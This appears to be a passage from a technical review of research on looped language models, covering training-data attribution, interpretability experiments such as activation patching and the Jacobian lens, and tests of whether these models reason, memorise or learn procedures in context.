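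Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used a related method on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Scores for single documents were too noisy, so they combined the scores by type of writing. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, describes the results in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). Stories and conversations had an unusually strong influence on questions about social situations. Science reasoning was more like the two tests of factual knowledge, because all three drew more on explanatory writing. Reasoning therefore doesn't have one typical source that separates it from recall.

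### Do influence estimates predict retraining?

Ruis and colleagues checked their method by removing influential documents and retraining, but only for fine-tuning. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) object that such studies of pretraining, the main stage of training, do not verify that the influential documents have the property that matters.

Researchers tested whether influence functions can find the training sentences behind a recalled fact. They trained small models with and without the sentences that support particular facts, then tested influence functions on the facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present. Even in the best case, only 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. The source of a recalled fact therefore often fails to rank near the top, so an answer's absence from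 the top-ranked sentences is weak evidence that the model didn't recall it.

Influence functions can still find large groups of useful documents. Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar sentences chosen at random. The models had evidently learned part of each pattern from sentences that didn't contain it. In an example from Sindlinger and colleagues, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself".

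Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, ran a similar test on arithmetic. They trained small models on web text and synthetic calculations, including ones that multiply first and then add. The test problems reversed the order, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3 to get 156. The larger model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 test problems, although its training data contained no calculations in that order.

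Lee and colleagues estimated influence by tracing the actual training updates backwards. Over a whole training run of the smaller model, the estimates barely predicted the effects of removing data, with rank correlations of about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Over stretches of 100 updates in the larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. But the scores of individual pieces of text did not carry over to a run with a different random seed. Which particular documents matter seems to depend partly on chance, but the kinds of document that matter are more stable.

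They also removed whole kinds of data just as the larger model was beginning to learn the task. Each removal took out an eighth of the data, and the table shows averages over three runs.

| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples in the test's format | 0 |
| Single sums and products | 126 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

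This seems to be strong evidence that the model needed worked examples, though perhaps mainly to learn how to read the test questions and write the answers. The code and the descriptions in words also showed calculations step by step, in other formats.

These results don't directly refute Ruis and colleagues, who used a different estimate and much larger models. But they do make it hard to rely on a ranking that hasn't been tested by retraining, especially for single documents. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of changing the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the conclusion they want.

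### Learning a procedure and devising one

A model that learned to calculate slopes from documents explaining how may still have a general procedure. People learn the school method of addition from teachers, and it works for sums the teacher never showed them. So evidence that a model uses a general procedure doesn't show that the model devised it. Tests on unseen questions can't show that either, because a procedure copied from a textbook works on them just as well.

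*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a model can learn a procedure from a written description. The researchers trained models on the code of small invented functions and, for half of the functions, also on examples of inputs and results. They then asked the models for the results of the other functions, giving only a function's name and an input in the prompt.

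Training on the code alone did not teach the models to execute it. They also had to learn from the other functions, either before or afterwards, how code relates to results. With both kinds of training, the code of one function could replace up to 100 examples of its use, though the models were still less reliable than when they had the code in the prompt. A model can therefore learn a procedure from a textbook explanation in its training data, but only if it also learns from other data how to turn explanations into actions.

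A model can also learn something much narrower from demonstrations than the procedure behind them. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on worked solutions to half of the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles based on stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, but not on a related set of detective puzzles. The model scored close to chance on the detective puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement.

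Researchers can show that a model learned a procedure without being taught it only if the training data don't spell that procedure out, as in the addition task of Saunshi and colleagues. Claude's internal method for 36 + 59 probably wasn't spelled out in its training data either. For models trained on ordinary text, researchers would have to remove the explanations and worked solutions, then test whether the model still learns the procedure.

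### Tracing a looped model

Nobody outside the company can do any of this for most leading models, because the training text is secret. Even models that anyone can download often come without their training data. Ruis and colleagues had access through Cohere, where several of them worked. Computation is becoming less of an obstacle. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports an influence search over 160 billion tokens, without sampling, for a model with 8 billion parameters.

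In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) adapted influence estimates to looped models. A looped model's gradient is a sum with one term for each repeat, so they could also split a training example's influence on an answer by repeat.

Researchers studying a looped model trained on Sudokus used a puzzle's influence on its own solution as a sign of memorisation. Puzzles with more influence on their own solutions also tended to have more influence on the solutions of new puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This is another sign that memorising and generalising can occur together. But a puzzle with a large gradient tends to score highly on both measures, which may explain part of the correlation.

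The study also covered a looped language model with 328 million parameters, trained with an average of four repeats of its looped layers. When the model answered grade-school word problems, nearly all the influence of the training examples fell on the last few repeats, however many it ran. Its accuracy stopped improving after four repeats. The study did not include a matched unlooped model or test its influence estimates by retraining.

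Researchers could test the 2025 claim by training a looped model and two unlooped ones on the same text in the same order, with one unlooped model matching the looped model's parameter count and the other matching its compute. They would choose reasoning questions that all three models answer well, then use text search and influence estimates to find the documents that contain the answers and the documents that show the method. They would then retrain each model without the answer documents, without the method documents, and, as a control, without an equal number of random documents. They would need to run each version several times.

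| What the model relies on | Without the answers | Without the method |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| A procedure learned from written explanations | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| A procedure that training found without them | Little change | Little change |

If looping favours procedures over memorisation, removing documents that give the answers from the training data should harm the looped model less than the unlooped ones. If removing documents that explain the method also harmed it less, looping would seem to help the model learn procedures that no document explains. Both tests should be done by retraining the models without those documents, because influence scores may not be comparable between models whose gradients combine different numbers of passes through the same layers.

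Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Saunshi and colleagues came close to the necessary setup by training looped and unlooped models on the same public text, but they compared only the models' performance. A smaller version would take much less compute. Lee and colleagues trained a 152-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, which was small enough for them to continue its training 18 times with different data removed.

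## Can looking inside a model show that it reasoned?

Training data can show where a model could have learned a method, but not whether it uses that method to answer a particular question. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's internal states while it answers.

Looped models are a natural place to look for reasoning, because each repeat might be a reasoning step. Their accuracy often rises with the number of repeats, as it would if they were reasoning, but other processes would make it rise too. The table shows what these processes could look like for the question "8 + 5 + 4 =".

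| Explanation | How the model might arrive at 17 |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | It computes 13 in an early repeat and adds 4 in a later one |
| Gradual refinement | It starts with a rough estimate, such as 15 to 20, and narrows it down |
| Search | It moves from one candidate answer to another until it reaches one that fits |
| Added depth | It does what a deeper unlooped network would do, and its repeats don't correspond to steps |

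These explanations can overlap. For example, a model could do both additions within one repeat and use the others to refine the result. Measuring accuracy after each repeat can't distinguish between the explanations, since all four predict an improvement.

### Reading and changing internal states

The logit lens, which Kohli and colleagues used on their small networks, decodes an intermediate state with the model's own output stage. It needs no extra training, but it assumes that intermediate layers represent information in the same form as the last layer.

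A probe, such as the trained decoder of Massoli and colleagues, doesn't need this assumption. It is a small separate model that learns to predict something, such as the sum of the first two numbers, from the internal states. A probe can find information that the logit lens misses, but it can also perform some of the computation itself. If a state contains 8 and 5, a powerful probe could learn to add them even if the model never does.

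Neither method shows that the model uses the information, as *Where's the Plan?* (2026) notes about probes. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the model's internal state and checking whether the answer changes. In activation patching, which *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes in detail, they run a model on two versions of a question and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. For example, the questions might be 8 + 5 + 4 and 8 + 6 + 4. If researchers replace the intermediate sum in the first run, 13, with the 14 from the second, a model that uses this sum should answer 18 instead of 17.

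The new answer has to be the right one for the new value. If the model answers 3 or "purple", the change may only have damaged the computation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats the difference between a correct new answer and a wrong one as the key diagnostic. Researchers also have to copy the right part of the state. A state from late in the second run may already contain 18, and copying it would change the answer even if the model never used 14.

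Finding a 13 inside a model as it works out 8 + 5 + 4 proves little unless researchers also test whether changing the 13 changes the answer. The model may have memorised that the sum is 17, or estimated its rough size and worked out the last digit separately. The 13 could still appear, because "8 + 5" is so often followed by 13 in ordinary text. In that case, changing the 13 to 14 would leave the answer at 17.

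Failing to find 13 proves little either. The model may add 5 and 4 first, making the intermediate value 9. It may hold 13 at a token the researchers didn't examine. Or it may represent 13 in a form that the output stage can't read, such as the set of remainders that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama.

Both problems occur in a real model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), using a readout they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the state affect the model's later output, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This lets them translate a state into words even where the logit lens gives nonsense, and swap the part of a state that stands for one word with the part that stands for another.

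Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and could read the word "Spanish" in its internal state. When they swapped that word for "French" and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In another test, Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke its own lines at about the right place. It must have kept track of the line length in some form, but the researchers could read numbers inside the model only when they asked it about the length.

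### Intermediate results in conventional models

These experiments on Claude show what good evidence of a multi-step computation can look like, although Claude is not known to be a looped model. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" became readable in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

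They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The internal representation of "spider" might already include the number 8, in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

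They also gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which equals 49. The value 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only near the end. Activation patching confirmed that the values mattered at those depths.

This result is compatible with earlier studies that found models' arithmetic to be less orderly. Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, and Nikankin and colleagues had described a "bag of heuristics" in other models. Both findings concern single operations. A model could perform the operations of a longer calculation in order, as a procedure requires, while using a collection of partial rules for each one.

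The method also works poorly for number words. In a test with 192 swaps, the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals or number words in questions about them. The answer changed as expected in 76 cases, most reliably for countries. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers somewhere else or represent them in a form that the lens doesn't capture. So when a swap fails, as it did for 30% of the two-step questions in the larger models, it is unclear whether the model reached the answer another way.

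### Looking for steps in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, searched for hidden steps in Huginn, the looped model of Geiping and colleagues. They gave it 2,000 short calculations with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to answer immediately. With 16 repeats of its loop, the model got only 19% right.

The analysis of hidden steps used 67 of these questions, all of which Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, the researchers tracked how the intermediate result, 6, and the final result, 7, ranked among all the tokens in the readout. If Huginn worked step by step, 6 should have risen before 7.

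The intermediate and final results both rose quickly in the first few repeats, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. Lu and colleagues report that the two changed places around the sixth repeat in most examples. They suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but leave this for later work.

The readouts depended heavily on the layer and the method the researchers used. After the last of the four layers in Huginn's loop, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", but passing the same state through the model's coda before the output stage gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda gave words such as "answer". Someone who had used only one readout at one layer could have concluded that the model was not handling numbers at all.

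Lu and colleagues also tested Huginn on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, without letting it write out any reasoning.

| Repeats | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under lenient scoring. Geiping and colleagues found a much larger benefit from looping on these problems, but they let the model write out its steps. Looping therefore seems to help Huginn write better steps far more than it helps the model solve problems without writing them.

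The researchers caution that their results don't rule out hidden reasoning, which may be too subtle or too spread out for these readouts to detect, and they recommend activation patching. The model also fails four fifths of these simple calculations, so it may have no reliable two-step procedure to find, and some of its correct answers may be memorised or lucky. In their main analysis, the researchers examined the state only once per repeat, so they would have missed two steps taken within the same repeat.

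A readout can easily miss something in this model. In a later study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave Huginn the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". When they fitted the lens to the end of the loop, "Tokyo" became clearly readable only in the last few of 16 repeats. With lenses fitted to earlier points, it was readable from the second or third repeat onwards. The first lens missed it in the early repeats because each lens worked only for the one or two repeats before the point it was fitted to.

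### Do changing answers show faithful reasoning?

The Ouro team, which built the other main looped language model, made the much more positive claim that its model's hidden states are faithful, because the model has to pass through them to reach its answer. The team calls a reasoning process faithful if it is procedurally correct and causally connected to the final answer, so that altering the process would alter the answer. Readers of a written chain of thought can't be sure it is faithful, because the model may have settled on an answer first and then written a justification.

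The researchers could not alter the hidden states, so they looked for indirect evidence. They gave the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro 1,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, many of them ambiguous, and asked whether the questions in each pair meant the same thing. The answers after the second and third repeats agreed on 551 pairs, and those after the second and fourth on only 361. Probes of the state at the end of one repeat also could not reliably predict the answer after the next. By contrast, in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a conventional reasoning model, a probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning.

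The changing answers are good evidence that the later repeats affect the result, but they don't show that the process is correct. A model that tossed a coin after every repeat would also change its answers, and no probe could predict them in advance. With two possible answers, its second and fourth tosses would agree on about 500 of the 1,000 pairs. Ouro's agreed on only 361, possibly because the model moved from mostly "yes" to mostly "no", or the reverse, for reasons unrelated to the particular questions.

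The figures also put an upper limit on the model's accuracy. When two yes-or-no answers differ, one must be wrong. The answers after the second and fourth repeats differed on 639 pairs, so their average accuracy would be only 68% even if both were right on every other pair.

Stable answers would not have shown that the states were unfaithful either. If a model answers an easy question correctly after one repeat, its answer can stay the same in later repeats even if the states are faithful. Whether answers change between repeats is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness. Under the Ouro team's own definition, testing faithfulness requires an experiment that alters the states.

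### Changing the states of looped models

Wang and Reid ran this kind of experiment on the larger Ouro model, which has 2.6 billion parameters, using the same 192 swaps as Gurnee and colleagues. For example, if a question is about France and they replace "France" with "China" in the model's internal state, the answer should change to the one for China. The table shows how often the answer changed as expected.

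| Repeats in which they made the swap | Answers that changed as expected (%) |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38 |
| 2 only | 21 |
| 3 only | 29 |
| 4 only | 25 |

Qwen3.6-27B, an unlooped model about ten times as large, scored 42%. Ouro's readable concepts therefore influence its answers about as often as a conventional model's do. This is much better evidence for the causal part of the faithfulness claim than the changing answers were.

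But the states don't behave like a chain in which each link depends on the one before. When a swap made only in the second repeat failed, the new answer had usually risen to about seventh place by the end of that repeat. By the end of the fourth, it had fallen to 44th and the original answer was back in first place, because the later repeats had rebuilt the original concept from other information in the state. A swap made only in the fourth repeat often came too late, because the original answer was already well established.

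Wang and Reid also removed a single concept from the second repeat, and Ouro still gave all 42 of its originally correct answers. When they removed the ten concepts that best described each state, it gave only 6 of them. If they had removed only one concept, the second repeat would have seemed unimportant.

Huginn receives its input again at every repeat, so the researchers could replace that input partway through the loop with one from a prompt that differed by a single word. In all 30 trials, Huginn gave either the correct continuation of the new prompt or the answer it normally gives to that prompt, even when the change came at the twelfth of 16 repeats. The old answer faded within about two repeats, and the new one ranked near the top after about four.

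So Huginn can compute its answers to these short prompts in a few repeats, without relying on a long chain of earlier ones. The maze networks of Bansal and colleagues recovered from similar changes, although their task needed many steps. Recovery alone is therefore consistent with both a procedure and gradual refinement. The number of repeats needed to recover is more informative, especially if it increases with the length of the problem.

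A few examples from Ouro suggest that harder questions take more repeats. When Wang and Reid asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top answer after one repeat. When they asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first repeat produced words such as "footwear" and the second produced "Italy". For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared from the second repeat, but the full answer settled only in the fourth.

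The readout doesn't show whether the model adds by refining an estimate or by working through a series of steps. "Eighty" may be a rough estimate of 85, or it may be the tens total after carrying the 1, since 40 and 30 alone make only 70.

### Settled states and early answers

If each repeat of the loop did a new step, we would expect the model's state to keep changing until the work was done. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tracked the states of four looped models on grade-school word problems. In Huginn and two others, each layer in the loop soon settled into its own state, so every further repeat went through nearly the same cycle. The state of the fourth model, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, kept drifting.

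Once a model has settled in this way, further repeats add little, so they can't be carrying out many new steps. But settling doesn't show whether the model followed a procedure or gradually refined its answer, because either process should leave the answer alone once it has finished. A state can even settle on a wrong answer, as Ren and Liu saw in a Sudoku solver.

Blayney and colleagues also compared the looped models with conventional ones. A conventional model tends to mix information between tokens first, then build up a useful representation of the text, and finally sharpen its prediction of the next token. In most of the looped models, every repeat went through similar stages. Each repeat is therefore more like a complete pass through a small ordinary model than a single operation such as adding two numbers. This fits refinement well, but a complete pass could also include a reasoning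 step.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined eight looped models. For every token in a model's answer, they found the repeat after which the most likely token no longer changed. In six of the models, including all four versions of Ouro, this was the first repeat for 76% to 89% of tokens. In Huginn, only 33% of tokens were final after the first repeat, and it took 8 to 11 repeats to reach 90%.

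These patterns were nearly the same on harder mathematics problems. The average number of times the leading token changed differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels. The one exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where the leading token changed an average of 1.3 times for one-digit numbers and 1.7 times for three-digit numbers.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model spends most of its repeats reasoning about each token, but they don't show that the later repeats are useless. Most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict from the text before them, and the models had written that text using all their repeats. If 11% to 24% of tokens change after the first repeat, a solution of 100 tokens contains 11 to 24 such changes, and a single wrong number can make the final answer wrong. This would help explain why the Ouro-Thinking models did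 so badly on OlympiadBench with a single repeat.

A changing state is not evidence of further reasoning either. In Ouro and two of the other models, 73% to 88% of the change in the output probabilities came after the most probable token had stopped changing. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) likewise found that in Huginn and Ouro, an intermediate answer can match the final one while the scores of the possible answers keep changing.

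Olszowiec and colleagues also tested whether the repeats do different jobs, as the layers of a deeper unlooped network can. They looked at the attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens a layer draws information from. In the last layer of each loop, the heads kept their roles from one repeat to the next. This makes it less likely that a looped model simply works like a stack of distinct layers, although other parts of the loop could still behave differently across repeats.

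### Models trained to reason without writing

Intermediate results are easier to find in models that learned from worked solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two such models, Coconut and CODI. Both feed their last internal state back in as the next input, rather than writing a reasoning step as text or looping their layers. In this study, they did so six times before answering.

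When Dilgren and Wiegreffe skipped all six hidden steps on two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer. Earlier work had credited the models' high scores on these puzzles to a hidden search through many possibilities. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the same data to train models that could answer with hidden steps, with written steps or immediately. Hidden steps improved accuracy on the puzzles by at most 0.3 percentage points over immediate answers. The advantage reported in the earlier work had come from training on worked solutions. ARC Prize also found, in its audit of a puzzle solver, that repeated passes mattered more in training than when the model answered.

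On arithmetic word problems, the models needed their hidden steps, and the logit lens often revealed the expected calculations. For a problem asking how long someone spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, the readouts showed 30, then 40, then 70. Depending on the model, a complete expected solution appeared in up to 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, and less often when the answer was wrong.

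They counted a value as found if it was among the ten most likely tokens, so some matches could be accidental. They therefore developed a stricter check that changes the numbers in the problem and tests whether the readouts change accordingly. This check confirmed a sequence of steps for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones.

These results show that hidden states can hold a readable series of steps, but not that a model would learn to use its states this way from ordinary text. Coconut's training replaces written steps with hidden ones, and CODI's matches the two. Huginn had no such guidance, which may be one reason Lu and colleagues found so little order in its states.

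### What would justify the claim

No single readout or intervention is enough to attribute an answer to an internal procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, asks for several kinds of evidence together: restoring a part of the state brings the behaviour back, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler version of the mechanism still works, and the result holds for new examples. For a model that answers "8 + 5 + 4 =" with 17, a convincing set of findings would be:

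1. The value 13 appears before 17 does, and the corresponding values appear for other numbers.
2. Replacing 13 with 14 changes the answer to 18, and replacing it with 17 changes the answer to 21, which needs a carry that a simple heuristic would miss.
3. Replacing an unrelated part of the state leaves the answer at 17.
4. Removing 13 everywhere the model holds it makes the model fail, and putting it back restores the answer.
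5. The same parts of the model do this for unseen numbers and different wordings, and longer sums take more layers or repeats.

The replacements would have to work on the specific question being studied, not just on average. If they work on 70% of similar questions, the model may have answered the other 30% in some other way.

A model that fails some of these tests may still have used a procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that replacing a value in a model's internal state can fail because the new value doesn't fit the rest of the state, because several mechanisms do the same job, or because the information is spread across the state. Ouro, for example, can rebuild a concept after researchers change it, which can make it hard to test whether the model used a procedure.

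Among looped models, the small networks of Kohli and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard, because the evidence combines readouts, restored states and tests on new combinations of facts. For looped models trained on ordinary text, researchers have shown that some readable concepts influence the answer, but they have not yet followed a calculation from one intermediate result to the next and shown that each one determines what comes after it.

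## Is there evidence of meta-strategies, beyond single procedures?

A looped model that reliably adds numbers or follows chains of facts may still have learned only that one procedure. In their 2025 claim, Geiping and colleagues go further and mention meta-strategies, but they don't define the term. If a meta-strategy is a way of choosing, combining, adapting or acquiring procedures, researchers can test for these four abilities separately, because a model could have any of them without the others.

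| Ability | Possible test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between procedures | Problems that look alike but need different methods | The model uses one method for all of them, or chooses by the wording |
| Giving harder inputs more effort | Problems with a known number of steps, where the model sets its own number of repeats | Longer problems get no more repeats, or the extra repeats don't improve the answers |
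| Learning a procedure from the prompt | Examples of a rule that is absent from the training data | The answers follow the closest rule from training |
| Carrying a method to another task | A task with the same structure but a different subject and wording | The model needs as much training as one that never learned the original task |

Extra effort is the weakest sign of a meta-strategy, because a fixed procedure also takes longer on a longer problem. Column addition, for example, takes ten steps for ten-digit numbers and two for two-digit numbers, without any decision about how hard to try.

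### More repeats for harder questions

Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn's loop on each token once two successive repeats gave nearly the same output probabilities (a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.0005). On MMLU benchmark questions, the model took an average of 3.5 more repeats for moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. Stopping early lowered its score on a conversation test only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

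Uncertainty is a simpler explanation for the number of repeats than reasoning. If the repeats were steps of reasoning, we would expect mathematics to need more of them than moral judgements. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and one more repeat shifts the logarithm of their odds by 0.1. If the tokens were equally likely before the shift, the divergence is about 0.00125, so the loop continues. If one token already had a probability of 99%, the same shift gives a divergence of about 0.00005, so the loop stops. The stopping rule therefore gives more repeats to questions with several plausible answers, even if the model does nothing different on them.

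*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Its models had no learned rule for when to stop, yet they stayed uncertain for more repeats on harder expressions, and their internal states settled more slowly. By contrast, on Chen's graph task, where the number of steps is known, a model that had learned when to stop did not run for longer on longer questions.

Geiping and colleagues also found that Huginn benefited from more repeats when its prompt contained more examples. On ARC-Challenge science questions, its accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 repeats without examples, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. They conclude that the model uses the extra repeats to draw information from the examples. This is better evidence than stopping times, because the extra repeats improved the answers. But a prompt with 50 examples is also much longer,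 so a control with equally long, unhelpful text would show whether the examples themselves made the difference.

In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3, a conventional model, looped three of its middle layers, and gave those layers access to their states from earlier repeats. They trained a separate component, called a halting head, to control when the looping stops. For each of the halting head's training examples, they ran up to 16 repeats and recorded whether continuing would reduce the model's error. The halting head learned to predict this from the current state.

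They tested the 1.7-billion-parameter version on 2,400 mathematics questions, and called a question hard if the model got it wrong after one repeat. In one setting, hard questions received 3.10 repeats on average and easy ones 2.50. Hard questions received more repeats in all eight sets of 300 questions, but the gap ranged from 0.01 to 1.35. The average for easy questions ranged from 1.97 to 3.65 across the sets, a wider spread than the largest gap between hard and easy questions. The model scored 53.6% in this setting, less than the 54.7% it got with two repeats for every question.

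In the main setting, every question got at least two repeats, and 97.3% got exactly two. The gap between hard and easy questions shrank to 0.06 repeats, but accuracy rose to 56.9%. Only about 65 questions got extra repeats, and on 56 of them the answer changed from wrong to right. That is far better than chance, because of all the questions the model got wrong after two repeats, it got only 14% right with any other number of repeats up to 16.

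The halting head evidently learned where extra computation helps. But it learned this from labels that marked when to continue, and Wang and colleagues trained a separate head for each task, so this is not a general strategy that emerged from ordinary training. Halting heads also don't always help. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) found that a model of the same size without one did better at an equal number of repeats.

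### Recalling a rule or working one out

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. It comes closest to acquiring a new procedure, but the examples may only help the model recognise a rule it already learned in training.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that can distinguish memorising the training tasks from learning a general procedure. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each pairing a list of inputs x with a result y, the dot product of w and x plus random noise. The model has to predict y for the next x. In training, it sees many examples but only M different tasks.

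Two ideal methods serve as comparison. One remembers the M training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The other is ridge regression, which calculates a rule directly from the examples:

```
recall:            w = sum of (weight_i × w_i)
                   weight_i proportional to exp(-(squared errors of w_i) / (2σ²))
ridge regression:  w = (X^T X + σ² I)^-1 X^T y
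```

Here w_i is a training task, X and y hold the examples, σ² is the variance of the noise (0.25 in the main experiments), and I is the identity matrix.

The difference is easy to see with one number instead of eight. Suppose the only training tasks were y = 2x and y = 5x, and the prompt gives the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), which fit y = 3x. The squared errors total 5 for y = 2x and 20 for y = 5x, so recall puts almost all the weight on y = 2x and predicts 6 for x = 3. Ridge regression gives w = 15 / (5 + 0.25) ≈ 2.86 and predicts 8.6, close to the correct 9.

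With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recall method, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of each task made the model more like recall below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. The result above the threshold is surprising because recall would have given a lower error on the training tasks.

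Below the threshold, a smaller version of the model first approached ridge regression and later moved towards recall. That is the reverse of grokking, where memorisation comes first. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) tracks such changes in more detail by comparing a model's predictions during training with those of four ideal predictors, some of which memorise while others generalise. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds the effect of task diversity in other settings, such as predicting draws from urns.

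The evidence on whether having fewer parameters helps a model generalise is mixed. In the smaller model of Raventós and colleagues, adding layers or lengthening the vectors raised the threshold of task variety needed for generalisation. This fits the 2025 claim, although all the layers were distinct, so the experiment did not test repetition. In their larger model, longer vectors made no difference. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found that the number of layers did not affect how wide a range of directions the training tasks had to cover for the model to generalise.

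Above the threshold, the model can learn any rule of this form from examples, so it can acquire one kind of procedure. But ridge regression is itself a single procedure, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model could learn a different kind of rule.

Looping suits this sort of learning because many methods for fitting a rule to data repeatedly make the same small correction. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews experiments in which looped transformers did as well as much deeper models with more parameters at fitting linear rules, decision trees and small neural networks. It also describes a proof that, for linear regression, a trained looped model carries out one step of gradient descent per loop.

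### Do looped models rely more on context?

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three language models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first has 36 distinct layers and 3 billion parameters. The second, a looped model, has 28 distinct layers and runs eight of them twice, for an effective depth of 36. The third, a depth-grown model, starts with four layers and grows to 36 during training by repeatedly duplicating its middle layers. The copies then train separately, so they can become different.

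The looped model's predictions improved more over the course of a document than the ordinary model's. But they started and ended worse, so part of the larger improvement comes from the poor start. On grade-school word problems, the looped model did better with any number of examples in the prompt, but the ordinary model had nearly caught up at eight. If the looped model were better at learning from examples, its lead should have grown as examples were added. Only the depth-grown model's lead grew, to about 7 percentage points. Each model was trained only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

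Two smaller experiments used several runs each. In one, the models read strings from an invented formal language and had to predict which symbols could come next. A two-layer block looped six times did better than 12 distinct layers on languages absent from training. However, Kapl and colleagues chose the vector length that worked best for each design, and the looped model's vectors were twice as long, so by the usual count each of its layers did about four times as much computation. The depth-grown model also did better than the ordinary one, with vectors of the same length.

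The other experiment tests whether a model relies on context or memory. The model sees eight labelled images of handwritten characters, then has to label a ninth. In training, each character always has the same label and the ninth character is always among the eight, so the model can either memorise the labels or look them up in the prompt. Kapl and colleagues tested lookup with new characters and changing labels, and memory with familiar characters that were not among the eight. A four-layer block looped three times stayed better at lookup than a model with 12 distinct layers, but was worse at remembering.

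An ordinary four-layer model is the most informative control. It was about as good at looking up as the looped and depth-grown models. Like them, it also learned sooner than the 12-layer model when labels changed in every training example, which made memorising useless. The looped model's advantage over 12 distinct layers therefore doesn't require repeating layers. Having fewer distinct layers may be enough, which would support the part of the 2025 claim about few parameters. But the depth-grown model ended up with 12 distinct layers and still behaved much like the four-layer one, so how training starts may also matter.

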